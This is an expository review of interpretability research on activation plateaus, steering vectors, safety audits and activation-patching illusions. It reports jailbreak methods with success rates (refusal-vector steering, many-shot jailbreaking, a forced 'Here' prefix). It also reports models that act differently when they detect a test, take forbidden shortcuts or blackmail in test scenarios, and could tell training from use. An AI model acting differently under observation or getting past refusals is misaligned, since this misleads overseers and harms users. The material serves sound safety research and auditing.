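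Even in toy networks, researchers dispute whether training leads to computation in superposition. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) describes a network with 50 neurons that must compute 100 features. One group argued that in the standard version, the network mostly exploits a quirk of the task. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim later showed that a different training loss does produce computation in superposition.

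### Are SAE errors unusually harmful?

In early 2024, the errors in SAE reconstructions looked surprisingly harmful. In GPT-2 small, replacing an activation with its reconstruction changed the next-token probabilities 2 to 4.5 times as much as replacing it with a random point at the same distance from the original. This suggested that SAEs were losing something important to the model's predictions.

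Lee and Heimersheim confirmed the measurement but questioned the comparison with random points, which were generated with isotropic noise. When they used perturbations with the covariance of real activations instead, the reconstruction errors no longer stood out. The two had nearly the same effect at layer 6, though the match was worse at some other layers. The anomaly was therefore largely due to the model's unusual insensitivity to isotropic noise.

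SAE errors are still far from random. According to *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, a linear function of the original activation predicts about half of the error vector and over 90% of its length. An SAE therefore makes similar errors on similar activations. Researchers who patch in SAE reconstructions cannot assume that the errors will average out over many prompts, even if each error does no more damage than noise with the right covariance.

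All the directions in an SAE's dictionary affected the output more than isotropic noise did. Some had more effect than the better baseline, and some had less. SAEs that used fewer directions per activation had directions with more effect.

### Building activations out of SAE directions

If real activations are just sums of SAE directions, it should be possible to make a convincing one by picking some directions and adding them up. Giglemiani and colleagues tried three recipes, each of which copied its coefficients from a real activation:

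- **Random:** pick the directions at random.
- **Matched frequency:** replace each active direction with one that is active about as often.
- **Matched geometry:** choose the strongest direction for its frequency and its cosine with the original strongest direction, then choose the others so that their cosines with it match those in the real activation.

They then moved real activations towards these synthetic ones and recorded the point where the output changed fastest. They also ran the test with the step measured as a fraction of the distance to the target. In the table, mismatch is the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of these points for synthetic and real targets, so 0 means the distributions are identical.

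| Target | Length of step | Mismatch | Share of distance | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 20.6 | 0 | 52% | 0 |
| Synthetic, matched geometry | 21.7 | 0.11 | 56% | 0.22 |
| Synthetic, matched frequency | 24.9 | 0.31 | 57% | 0.27 |
| Synthetic, random | 25.7 | 0.39 | 55% | 0.19 |
| Gaussian with matched covariance | 26.2 | 0.44 | 65% | 0.62 |

Measured by step length, synthetic activations resembled real ones only when both frequency and cosine similarity matched. Giglemiani and colleagues conclude that a real activation is more than a "bag of SAE latents", where a latent is one of the SAE's learned directions. The last two columns weaken this conclusion, because matching the geometry also places the target closer to the starting point, so the change comes sooner. After accounting for distance, randomly chosen directions did slightly better than matched ones. Every direction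 tested also had the flaw that Lee and Heimersheim identified, because it subtracted the starting activation.

Perturbing the synthetic activations in random directions gave better evidence. Real activations had the flattest plateaus. The plateaus around matched-geometry activations were about as weak as those around Gaussian activations, and the plateaus around matched-frequency activations were weaker still. Reconstruction error accounted for little of the gap. All three kinds of synthetic activation lack some property of real ones, perhaps which features occur together, although the test covered only one layer of GPT-2 small.

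### Models that can tell they have been perturbed

A plateau could mean that the later layers erase a perturbation, or only that it has little effect on the next token. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026), Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues tested whether eight open-weight models of 8 to 36 billion parameters can report such a perturbation. While a model processed a chosen sentence, they either added Gaussian noise to the outputs of its attention and feed-forward layers or applied dropout, which sets a random share of the numbers to zero and scales up the rest.

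Models had to say which of two sentences in a prompt had been perturbed. When the perturbation was strong enough, every model reached about 80% accuracy or more, and most reached 100%. Below some minimum strength they did no better than chance, as one would expect inside a plateau. Over a range of strengths above that minimum, models located the perturbation and still answered simple questions about the sentences correctly. For Qwen3-32B, this range was a dropout rate of 18% to 54%. The simple questions also served as a control, because a model that was merely biased toward perturbed sentences would have got many of them wrong.

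Most models could also tell whether a single sentence had been perturbed without another sentence for comparison. When there was no perturbation, none of them reported one more than 12.6% of the time. At the highest perturbation strengths, most reported dropout at least 66% of the time and noise at least 95.9% of the time. Olmo3.1-32B rarely reported either, although it was good at locating them.

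Naming the type of perturbation was much harder. Only Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.8-27B became more accurate on both types as the strength increased. Qwen3-32B was strongly biased towards answering "dropout" and recognised even the strongest noise only 14.5% of the time. With the options "masking" and "jitter" instead, it recognised noise up to 86.7% of the time. Fifty pairs of unrelated labels, such as "vanilla" and "chocolate", did not produce this pattern.

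Perturbing only the first third of the layers made the sentence slightly easier to locate than perturbing all of them, so the later layers evidently do not erase this much noise. Information about an off-manifold state can reach the output even when the model's ordinary answers are unaffected. Some developers use dropout only in training, and Fornasiere and colleagues warn that a model that recognises it might learn to behave differently in training than in use. According to the tested models' documentation, none had been trained with either perturbation, and the experiment does not show any of them acting on what it detected.

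### Random noise and chosen directions

Random noise is a mild test because little of it lies along any one direction, and models are far more sensitive to some directions than others. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that sensitivity, measured by KL divergence, differed between directions by a factor of up to about 70.

Moving an activation in an ordinary direction can also take it off a plateau. In one experiment, Gemma-2-9B received the words "The other day I met someone who" and had its activation at layer 2 rotated. After a 20° rotation towards "female", the model wrote about a woman's earrings and engagement ring. After a 30° rotation towards "poor", it wrote about a man asking for bread and water. A useful model has to respond to such directions, because ordinary text also moves its activations along them.

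Ordinary training makes language models robust to small, random, off-manifold noise in their activations. When such noise disturbs an activation, the later layers partly bring it back towards natural activations, which researchers have also trained diffusion models to do. These layers offer little protection against a perturbation whose direction someone has chosen for its effect, as in steering or a worst-case attack.

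## Steering vectors whose states no prompt produces

Mishra and colleagues prove that, with probability one, no prompt puts a model in exactly the state that steering does. Steering easily removes a chat model's refusals, and safety researchers often take this as a sign that safety training is brittle. Some also treat it as evidence that a clever prompt could get the same result, an inference Mishra and colleagues object to. Their theorems concern only exact equality, however. Whether a steered model resembles a prompted one in practice depends on how close their states are and how similarly they behave.

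### Why a steered state matches no prompt

The argument extends the proof by Nikolaou and colleagues that two different prompts almost surely give different activations. In outline, that proof runs as follows:

1. Take two different prompts, and let r(Θ) and r′(Θ) be their states at some layer when the model has weights Θ. Define h(Θ) = ‖r(Θ) − r′(Θ)‖², which is zero only when the states coincide.
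2. If the feed-forward layers use a smooth function such as GELU, the states are real-analytic in the weights, which means that around any Θ they equal their own Taylor series. The same then holds for h.
3. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. For example, x − y is zero on a line in the plane, and a point drawn at random from the plane almost surely misses that line.
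4. Find a single setting of the weights for which the two prompts give different states. This shows that h is not zero everywhere, so random weights almost surely give h > 0.
5. A finite number of training steps preserves the result. There are only finitely many pairs of prompts, so the exceptions for all of them together still have probability zero.

For steering, let r̃ be the steered state of one prompt. It includes the vector v added at this position and the effects of adding v at every earlier position. We now study the function g = ‖r′ − r̃‖², and only step 4 needs new work.

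**For a random vector**, step 4 is immediate, because setting v to zero turns g into h, and Nikolaou and colleagues had already shown that h is not identically zero.

**A difference-of-means vector** v depends on the weights, so Mishra and colleagues have to construct suitable weights. In one case they switch off every layer, which leaves each state equal to its token's embedding. Suppose the steered prompt ends in "cat", the prompt it is compared with ends in "dog", and the two embeddings are perpendicular. Adding v to the "cat" state gives the "dog" state only if v equals the "dog" embedding minus the "cat" embedding. Since v is a difference of two averages, every prompt in the positive set would have to end in "dog" and every prompt in the negative set in "cat". The paper excludes this by assuming that no position holds the same token in every prompt of a set. Chat templates violate this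 assumption by putting the same markers in every prompt, but markers common to both sets cancel in the subtraction, so the example still works.

An adversarially chosen vector can produce a natural state at one position. If v is exactly the difference between two prompts' states there, adding v to the first prompt's state gives the second's. But steering adds the same v at the next position, where it almost surely doesn't equal the difference between the prompts' states, so the steered run diverges from the second prompt's run. Someone who can add a different vector at every position can instead copy all of the second prompt's states at that layer and reproduce its run exactly.

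The theorems also treat activations as real numbers of unlimited precision, but computers store them with finite precision. OpenAI's gpt-oss models have 2,880 numbers per position in the residual stream. At 16 bits each, a position has at most 2^46,080 possible states. With a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens, there are more possible prompts of about 2,600 tokens than possible states, so some of these prompts must share a last-token state. A steered state need not be one of the shared ones, but the exact theorems do describe an idealised model. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that their proof does not cover such rounding, but they found the same pattern when they repeated their experiments on a model compressed to 4-bit numbers.

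### Searching for a matching prompt

Mishra and colleagues tested two steering vectors, with ten prompts for each, on three small chat models: Qwen 2.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma 3 (1 billion) and Llama 3.2 (1 billion). They subtracted a refusal vector while the models read harmful requests, and added an "evil" persona vector while the models read questions about topics such as justice and power. When asked how to get ahead at work, the Llama model normally recommended clear goals and a strong network. Under the persona vector, it told the user not to hesitate to sabotage people.

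Mishra and colleagues looked for matching prompts with SipIt, the algorithm by which Nikolaou and colleagues recover a prompt from its activations. SipIt tries every vocabulary item in the first position, keeps the one whose activation matches, and moves to the next position. Because batch processing introduces small numerical errors, Mishra and colleagues accepted a match when the best token's activation was about ten times closer to the target than the runner-up's. SipIt recovered the original prompts from natural activations in all three models, but it failed at the first token every time on steered activations.

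That failure is less striking than it sounds. No earlier text affects the first position, so it has only one possible state per vocabulary item. In the Llama model, these are about 128,000 points in a 2,048-dimensional space, so almost any edit, however small, will produce a state that is not one of them.

When Mishra and colleagues took the closest token at each position regardless of the mismatch, they usually recovered the original prompt exactly, and otherwise got one that differed only slightly. The models gave their unsteered replies to these reconstructed prompts. Raising the steering strength did not bring other tokens closer.

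Let d be another token's state minus the original token's state. If we ignore the effects of steering at earlier positions, a step of λv puts the steered state at a squared distance of λ²‖v‖² from the original and λ²‖v‖² − 2λ(v·d) + ‖d‖² from the other token's state. The other token is closer only if 2λ(v·d) > ‖d‖², so if v is nearly perpendicular to all such differences, the original remains the nearest token even after a long step.

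So swapping one token apparently moves the state in quite different directions from the refusal vector, which is unsurprising because refusal depends on the meaning of the whole request. A better imitation would probably need different text before the request. SipIt can't find that text because it keeps the prompt's length fixed and commits to one token at a time.

Mishra and colleagues therefore tried longer prompts. They placed between 1 and 64 examples of other harmful requests, each followed by a compliant reply, before the final harmful request. This attack, called many-shot jailbreaking, relies on in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt. They compared the unsteered activations on the final request and reply, with the examples in the prompt, to the steered activations on the same text without the examples.

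In the Llama model, the two were closest with no examples. The distance grew as Mishra and colleagues added examples, even though the model mostly stopped refusing with 32 or 64. In the other two models, the distance rose only a little. They conclude that the two attacks get past refusal by different internal means.

The distance may be the wrong measure, though, because it covers all the coordinates of the state, and adding dozens of examples to the context changes more than how likely the model is to comply. A prompted state could match the steered one along the refusal direction and still be far from it overall. Comparing the two along that direction would have been a more direct test.

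The behaviour was not very similar either. An attack counted as successful if the reply lacked stock refusal phrases such as "I cannot". When asked for a program to hack into a secure network, the steered Llama model began to present one. With 32 examples, the model invited the user to write the program, and with 64, it outlined a social media campaign to promote a secure network.

Three smaller experiments also failed to reproduce the steered activations:

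- GEPA, an automatic prompt optimiser, wrote a prompt that told Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct not to refuse and quoted the opening of the steered reply. The model still refused.
- Prefix tuning placed up to 15 freely adjustable embeddings before the request, and these did not produce the steered reply. Jiang and Haghtalab proved that freely chosen embeddings can reach any state, so the failure may reflect the short prefix, the fixed request after it or a weak search.
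- Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct copied a steered reply word for word when the prompt contained it and asked for a copy. Its activations on the copied words still differed from the steered ones.

### Exact states, nearby states and similar behaviour

"No prompt reproduces steering" can mean that no prompt produces exactly the steered state, or that none produces a state within some tolerance ε of it. It can also mean that no prompt makes the model behave as it does under steering, whatever state the prompt produces, in which case the steering lacks **behavioural reachability**. Under a strict definition, behavioural reachability requires a prompt that gives nearly the same probabilities over replies as steering does. A looser definition requires only that the prompt make the model comply with the same request.

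The theorems show only that, in the idealised model, no prompt produces exactly the steered state. Even a tiny nudge breaks exact equality, so this result does not distinguish an artifact of the edit from a state that some prompt nearly produces. Mishra and colleagues leave closeness to future work, but they also write that "steered model behavior is not exhibited by any real prompt", which their proof does not establish.

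Whether a prompt can reach a steered state within a tolerance ε depends on the choice of ε. It could be the typical distance between two paraphrases of the same request, or the width of the activation plateau around the steered state. If a natural state lies on that plateau, its remaining difference from the steered state hardly affects what the model does next. If none does, the steered behaviour may depend on a state that text cannot approximate. Nobody has measured this for the refusal vector. The distances from SipIt and the example-filled prompts are upper limits on the distance to the nearest natural state, since a better search could find a closer one.

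The paper's own evidence suggests that text can often produce the same behaviour as steering. Mishra and colleagues devised an attack that forces the model's reply to begin with "Here", which usually continues as "Here is" and the requested material. The table gives the share of 572 harmful requests that each model answered without a stock refusal phrase.

| Model | No attack | "Here" attack | Steering |
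|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 55.9% | 99.7% | 100% |
| gemma-3-270m-it | 49.8% | 99.3% | 99.0% |
| gemma-3-1b-it | 47.7% | 77.4% | 100% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 16.1% | 96.0% | 98.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 39.7% | 98.1% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 3.8% | 92.8% | 99.0% |

The measure tends to overstate the success of the "Here" attack, because a reply that starts with "Here" is less likely to contain a stock refusal. For one request, gemma-3-1b-it began with "Here's a draft" and then added a strong warning. The attack also requires control over the start of the reply, which users don't have in an ordinary chat window. Even so, a single forced token removed most refusals in all six models, so loose behavioural reachability looks likely for refusal in models with ordinary safety training.

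Mishra and colleagues conclude instead that success with one kind of attack need not imply success with the other. Results from a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct hardened by latent adversarial training support this, since the model resisted every "Here" attempt but complied with 91% of requests under steering. They recommend that evaluators report resistance to prompts and resistance to activation edits separately, which is good advice whether or not the theorems are true.

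### A common quantity behind prompts and steering

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, argue that prompts and steering are closely related. In their account, a model holds something like a degree of belief that a certain behaviour is called for. Examples in the prompt add evidence, while steering changes the starting belief. In a simplified form, their model is

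log odds of the behaviour = b + am + cN^(1−α)

where N is the number of examples, m is the steering strength, b is the starting belief, and a, c and α are constants fitted to the data. The exponent 1 − α makes each further example count for less than the one before.

As a hypothetical example, if b = −6, c = 1 and α = 0.5, the behaviour reaches a probability of 50% after 36 examples, because √36 = 6 cancels b. A steering vector that adds 3 to the log odds reduces this to 9 examples. The probability follows an S-shaped curve when plotted against N^(1−α), and steering shifts the curve sideways.

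Bigelow and colleagues found such curves in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and steering shifted them as the model predicts. The fitted model also predicted behaviour at steering strengths left out of the fitting. They also tested Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-Instruct.

Mishra and colleagues call this a useful abstraction but say the two methods are not equivalent inside the network, because steering can produce states that no set of examples can. They compare the abstraction to an earlier theory that in-context learning is a form of gradient descent, which held in idealised models but was hard to confirm in real ones.

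The reply does not refute the belief model. A degree of belief is a single number and a state has thousands of coordinates, so two distant states can easily encode the same belief. Neither the theorems nor the distances in the many-shot experiment bear on whether prompted and steered states share that number. But curves fitted to behaviour do not establish a shared internal quantity either, because they would look the same if examples and steering acted through separate pathways whose effects added up only at the output. To settle this, someone would have to find the supposed belief in the activations and check that both methods move it by the amounts the curves imply.

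### Steering in safety audits

AI companies now use steering to audit models before release. A model that detects a safety test may behave better in the test than in real use. Auditors therefore look for directions that represent being tested, steer against them, and see whether behaviour gets worse. The audit is informative if the steered model behaves as the unsteered model would in real use when it detects no test, even if no prompt produces exactly the same state.

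*Tim Hua's Shortform* describes how Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. During later training, the model had become more aware of evaluations, and sparse autoencoder features related to testing had become more active. The researchers steered with those features and with vectors built from pairs of statements, one saying that a scenario was real and the other that it was fictional. The model then mentioned being tested less often.

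Misbehaviour also rose from 0% to 8%, according to *Balancing Rigor and Utility*. Mishra and colleagues attribute the 8% to one trial with one vector, so it does not show the typical effect of steering.

Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, were milder. According to the system card, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, suppressing evaluation awareness modestly increased cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts, and had little effect elsewhere. Anthropic's first explanation is that the model may be more willing to assist with misuse in real use than in tests. The second is that the model may recognise misuse partly by wondering whether a request is a test. It would then do this with real requests too, and steering would remove a safeguard it normally has. Mowshowitz also notes that steering mostly reduced what the model said about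 being tested and had less effect on its unspoken awareness.

Steering may also change behaviour for reasons unrelated to the model's awareness of being tested. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute repeated Anthropic's approach on GLM-5, an open-weight model, in a scenario where the model can use blackmail. gentic.news reports that vectors for unrelated subjects, such as where to place things on a shelf, changed the blackmail rate as much as vectors for evaluation did. If so, a rise in misbehaviour under steering is weak evidence that awareness of the test had been suppressing it.

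Language models respond so weakly to isotropic noise that almost any meaningful vector will seem to have a large effect compared with a random vector of the same length. Vectors built from unrelated pairs of real statements are a stricter control, and in GLM-5 the evaluation vectors did not have clearly larger effects than these.

In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, Hua and colleagues (2026) tested the method on a model whose deployment behaviour they knew. They had trained it to use Python type hints, which are optional labels for the kinds of data in a program, more often in evaluations than in deployment. Steering against evaluation awareness made the model write code in evaluations as it did in deployment. They computed the vector from the original model, before this training, so the vector could not simply encode the new habit. The result is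 good evidence of behavioural reachability, because real deployment prompts produce the behaviour that steering restored. However, a harmless coding habit is much simpler than a disposition to blackmail, and auditors of a new model have no known deployment behaviour to compare with.

Auditors can also read a model's internal states without editing them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards, uses white-box analyses of the model's internals to help assess how far its alignment tests can be trusted. For the later Mythos 5.2, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed audit transcripts, and a judge scored whether awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, by the LessWrong user cheema (2026), reports that such awareness had done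 so in 43% of transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 36% for Opus 5.5.

Every state examined this way comes from a real input, so the method avoids the problem of artificial states. But it does not show what the model would have done without the awareness. Cheema complains that the Mythos 5.2 system card gives almost no estimate of the size, or even the direction, of the awareness's effect on the model's behavior.

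A prompt can change whether a model believes it is being tested and still leave it in a state that text produces. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the LessWrong user peralice (2026) added one sentence to the start of a task that tempts models to cheat, telling them that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs without the sentence and 7% with it. Fable 5.1's rates were 57% and 53%. Peralice calls the work very tentative because it took only a couple of days. The method works better for raising suspicion than for removing it, since telling a model that it is not being tested may well make it more suspicious.

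Steering can be used in deployment as well as in audits. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it said in the system card that it would limit the model's help with developing frontier AI in a narrow set of cases, using methods that included steering vectors, without telling the user. Anthropic dropped the plan within 48 hours after heavy criticism, as Mowshowitz recounts in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Under such a policy, steering would put the model into states that no prompt can produce during ordinary use, even though the user controls only the text.

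## Patching experiments that get the right answer by the wrong mechanism

Activation patching uses only values from real runs, but the combination of those values may not occur on any prompt. If the patched model then gives the answer a researcher predicted, it may have used its normal mechanism or a part of the network that plays no role on real inputs.

### Why patching leaves the manifold

Grant and colleagues illustrate the problem with a disc. Suppose the activations for one class of input fill a disc of radius r around the origin. The points (r, 0) and (0, r) lie on its edge. Replacing the second coordinate of (r, 0) with that of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the disc, at a distance of r√2 from the centre.

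They also prove more generally that patching any single coordinate always keeps the activation inside a region only if each of that coordinate's values can occur with every combination of values the others take. Among convex regions, only boxes with sides parallel to the axes meet this condition. In any other convex region, patching between some pair of real activations gives an activation outside the region. The theorem does not establish how many pairs do this or how far outside the patched activations land.

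The result depends on the choice of axes, and nothing forces a researcher to use individual neurons. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced, looks for better ones. The researcher first guesses an algorithm that the network might be using, with some intermediate variable, and then tests the guess:

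1. Run the network on a base input and a source input, and store both activations.
2. Rotate both activations with a matrix R.
3. Replace some coordinates of the rotated base activation with those of the source, and rotate the result back.
4. Run the remaining layers. Compare the answer with the one the guessed algorithm would give if its variable had the source's value.

Gradient descent adjusts R to make the answers match as often as possible, while the network's weights stay fixed. The share of matches is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

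Geiger and colleagues give an example with a tiny network that computes "A and B" from two inputs of 0 or 1. Its hidden layer rotates the inputs by 20°, and the network outputs "true" if the two hidden values add up to more than 1.8. The input (0, 1) produces the hidden state (−0.34, 0.94), and (1, 1) produces (0.60, 1.28). Copying the first neuron's value from the (1, 1) run into the (0, 1) run gives (0.60, 0.94), a state that no input produces. These values add up to 1.54, so the network still outputs "false", although the guessed algorithm would now output "true".

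Undoing the rotation before the swap solves the problem. The swap turns (0, 1) into (1, 1), and rotating back gives (0.60, 1.28), a real state with the right answer. In the new axes, the four possible states are the corners of a square with sides parallel to the axes, so patching always produces one of the four.

*Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) applied a version of DAS to Alpaca, a chat model with 7 billion parameters, as it judged whether a price lay between two bounds. The method found directions for "above the lower bound" and "below the upper bound". The unpatched model answered correctly 85% of the time, and patching these directions gave the predicted answer about as often.

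Grant and colleagues found that three kinds of edit move activations away from their natural distribution. One came from the Alpaca experiment. The other two, both in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, were shifts by the difference between two means and sparse autoencoder reconstructions. They measured the change with the earth mover's distance, the average distance the points of one cloud must move to turn it into another, and used the distance between natural samples as a baseline. They stress that the divergence does not make the original conclusions wrong.

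### Harmless and pernicious divergence

A patched activation can be off the manifold without affecting the conclusion. Grant and colleagues call a divergence harmless if it lies in directions that don't affect the computation in later layers. If the next layer multiplies an activation h by a matrix W, and v is a vector with Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh. Adding v may take the activation far from any natural one, but it doesn't change the layer's output.

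A pernicious divergence switches on a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs but affects the answer after the edit. In one of their examples, a network sorts four-number activations into classes A and B with three hidden units. It answers A if any of the units is active. The third unit computes

ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

Class A contains the activations (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and class B contains (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The third unit is one for all four, so it can't separate the classes. The network must use the first two units to recognise class A, because each class A activation differs from (0, 0, 1, 0) only in one of them.

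The difference between the class means is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first B activation gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the network outputs A. But the first two units are still zero, and the output comes entirely from the third, which is now 0.5. A researcher who saw only the output might conclude that the vector had changed what the network normally uses to recognise class A. Adding the same vector to the other B activation also produces A, but through the first unit, which normally recognises class A. The same edit can therefore work through the normal mechanism on one input and a hidden pathway on another.

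A hidden pathway can also go unnoticed until the context changes. Grant and colleagues extend the example with a third class, C, and a separate signal that favours it. After the patch, a signal too weak to change any natural answer makes the network answer C. Testing the patch only in contexts without that signal would not reveal the problem.

Whether a divergence is harmful also depends on the claim. Which unit is responsible matters a great deal if a researcher claims to have found how the model recognises class A, but not if an engineer claims only that adding a vector makes the model answer A.

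One precaution is to train DAS to keep its patched activations close to natural ones. Grant and colleagues added a penalty on the distance between each patched activation and an average of natural activations with the same values of the guessed variables. In the Alpaca experiment, a small penalty reduced the divergence without lowering the interchange accuracy. In a small artificial network, alignments with less divergence also worked better on classes they had not been trained on. But the penalty applies to harmless divergence too, and a patched activation close to natural ones can still switch on a hidden pathway.

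### The subspace-patching illusion

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, had already constructed a hidden pathway of this kind. Patching along a single direction v of length one changes an activation h to

h + (v·h′ − v·h)v

where h′ is the activation from the other run. To change the answer as predicted, v has to differ between the two runs and be able to affect the output. The illusion arises when v gets these two properties from two unrelated directions. One is disconnected, which means that it varies with the input but later layers ignore it. The other is dormant, which means that it would affect the output but hardly varies on real inputs.

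The paper's smallest example is a network that takes a number x, computes the hidden state (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second value plus the third, which equals x. The first unit is disconnected from the output, the second is dormant because it is 0 for every input, and the third carries the signal. Patching from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1, along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, changes the hidden state from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as it would be for an input of 5, although the unit that normally carries the signal still holds 1.

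Makelov and colleagues then found the effect in GPT-2 small, using unfinished sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave some milk to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Earlier research had found that attention heads pass along which name came first, and that the feed-forward part of layer 8 contributes little. That part expands the residual stream's 768 numbers to 3,072 neurons and then compresses them back to 768, so at least three quarters of the directions in its hidden layer have no effect on its output.

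They ran DAS on these neurons and, for comparison, on the residual stream after layer 8. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. A value above 100% means the model preferred the wrong name on average.

| What they patched | Feed-forward neurons | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| Direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
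| That direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

In the residual stream, the three patches had similar effects. In the feed-forward neurons, most of the DAS direction's effect depended on a part that cannot influence the output on its own, and patching the whole layer slightly strengthened the right answer. Makelov and colleagues even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers.

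They expect such directions in most feed-forward layers between two model components that communicate through the residual stream, and it would be surprising if all those layers took part in the task. They recommend patching the residual stream instead, since every update to a token position has to pass through it.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, agree that this geometry is common but reject the word "illusion". They argue that natural activations generally vary along some directions that later layers ignore, so a genuine direction can also have a disconnected part. Their example is the third unit of the small network, which carries the signal. When its disconnected part is removed and the patch from 5 into 1 is repeated, the output is only 1.8, so the test wrongly rejects a genuine direction.

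The output of 1.8 comes from leaving the direction shortened after part of it is removed. Rescaling it to length one, as Makelov and colleagues do in their code, gives an output of 5, so the genuine direction passes. But the illusory direction then passes too, because a network with one output has only one direction left after the removal. The small network therefore can't show whether the test works. The test is more informative in GPT-2's feed-forward layer, which has 768 such directions.

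Wu and colleagues also doubt the evidence from real models. The feed-forward direction made GPT-2 choose the other name in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a null result. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually contribute to one signal, and that three with effects of this size would together change the answer. In their second experiment, on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction probably wouldn't work for other facts.

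The result with random weights is the best reason to keep the word "illusion", because a direction that works in an untrained layer is not evidence of what the layer learned. But the dispute was hard to settle with GPT-2 alone, since nobody had an independent record of which patches worked through the model's normal mechanism.

### Planting hidden pathways on purpose

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, created such a record by adding hidden pathways to the pretrained models GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. They used a gender task, in which the model continues a sentence such as "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she", and an agreement task, in which it continues "The keys near the cabinet" with "are" or "is".

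Each planted unit reads the input x of a later feed-forward layer and computes

a = ReLU(u·x − b)

where u is a chosen direction and b is slightly above the largest value of u·x on any benchmark prompt. The unit is therefore zero on all of those prompts, and the model's answers to them do not change. (Some other text might still activate it.) An edit that pushes u·x above b switches the unit on. Liu and Chen planted 24 units at a time, and connected them to the rest of the model in four ways:

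- **Silent:** new units that push directly towards one answer or towards a random token.
- **Hijack:** units that drive one existing neuron.
- **Distributed:** units that drive 64 existing neurons.
- **In-range:** units that drive 128 existing neurons but keep each one within its natural range, so that only the combination of values is unusual.

They then ran 1,405,500 interventions on the residual stream, using full patching, mean-difference vectors, several versions of DAS, and mixtures of DAS with random directions. An intervention succeeds if the model gives the source prompt's answer. A success counts as wrong-mechanism if that answer flips when they switch off the planted units.

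### Wrong-mechanism successes are often closer to the manifold

The obvious way to catch these cases is to measure how far the patched activation lies from natural ones. Liu and Chen evaluated each such measure by its AUROC, the chance that it gives a higher value to a random wrong-mechanism success than to a random genuine one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

On the gender task, the distance to the nearest natural activation and the distance to a flat surface fitted through nearby natural activations both scored between 0.21 and 0.46, depending on the model and the kind of pathway. These scores are below chance, so the wrong-mechanism successes tended to be closer to the manifold than the genuine ones. On the agreement task, the scores were also below chance in GPT-2 and Qwen but ranged from 0.47 to 0.62 in the two Pythia models, so reversing the measures would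 not make them reliable detectors.

Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small edit change the answer, while the normal mechanism often needs a larger one. This fits the activation plateaus around real activations, where small edits have little effect. The exact scores probably depend on how strongly Liu and Chen connected the planted units, which they fixed in advance. Distance carried some information when they included failed interventions, scoring between 0.53 and 0.84 at spotting edits in which a planted pathway supplied most of the push towards the answer, but researchers base their claims on the interventions that succeed.

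Distance from the manifold therefore does not by itself distinguish an artifact from a real mechanism, which is a problem for tools that rely on it. *reward-lens* (2026) describes a software library for studying reward models, which score the replies of other models during training. The library flags a patched activation if its Mahalanobis distance, which adjusts for how much natural activations vary in each direction, is above 2. It labels a flagged patch pernicious if the patch's effect is at least 10% of the original difference between the two runs. A genuine patch that needs a long step would get this label, but a short step through a hidden pathway would not. In Liu and Chen's tests, Mahalanobis distance scored from 0.28 to 0.82.

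### Clamping the later layers

Liu and Chen instead check what happens after the edit. They first record the range of each later feed-forward neuron's activation on natural prompts with the same answer, leaving out the most extreme 0.1% at each end. They then repeat the patched run with every one of these neurons clamped to its range, so a neuron that would exceed its usual maximum is held there. If the model still prefers its answer, unusual neuron values were not responsible for that preference.

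The score is the drop in the model's preference divided by the typical preference on natural prompts. Suppose a patched model prefers "she" to "he" by 4 points, clamping makes it prefer "he" by 1 point, and the typical preference is 5 points. The drop is then 5 points and the score is 1. A harmless divergence scores zero because it does not change the later neurons.

The table gives the range of AUROC across the four models and both tasks. The last column is for a version that moves each later layer's activation to a surface fitted through similar natural activations, then clamps it.

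| Planted pathway | Distance to nearest natural activation | Clamping | Fitting and clamping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 0.21–0.61 | 0.83–1.00 | 0.82–0.99 |
| Hijack | 0.25–0.60 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.85–0.95 |
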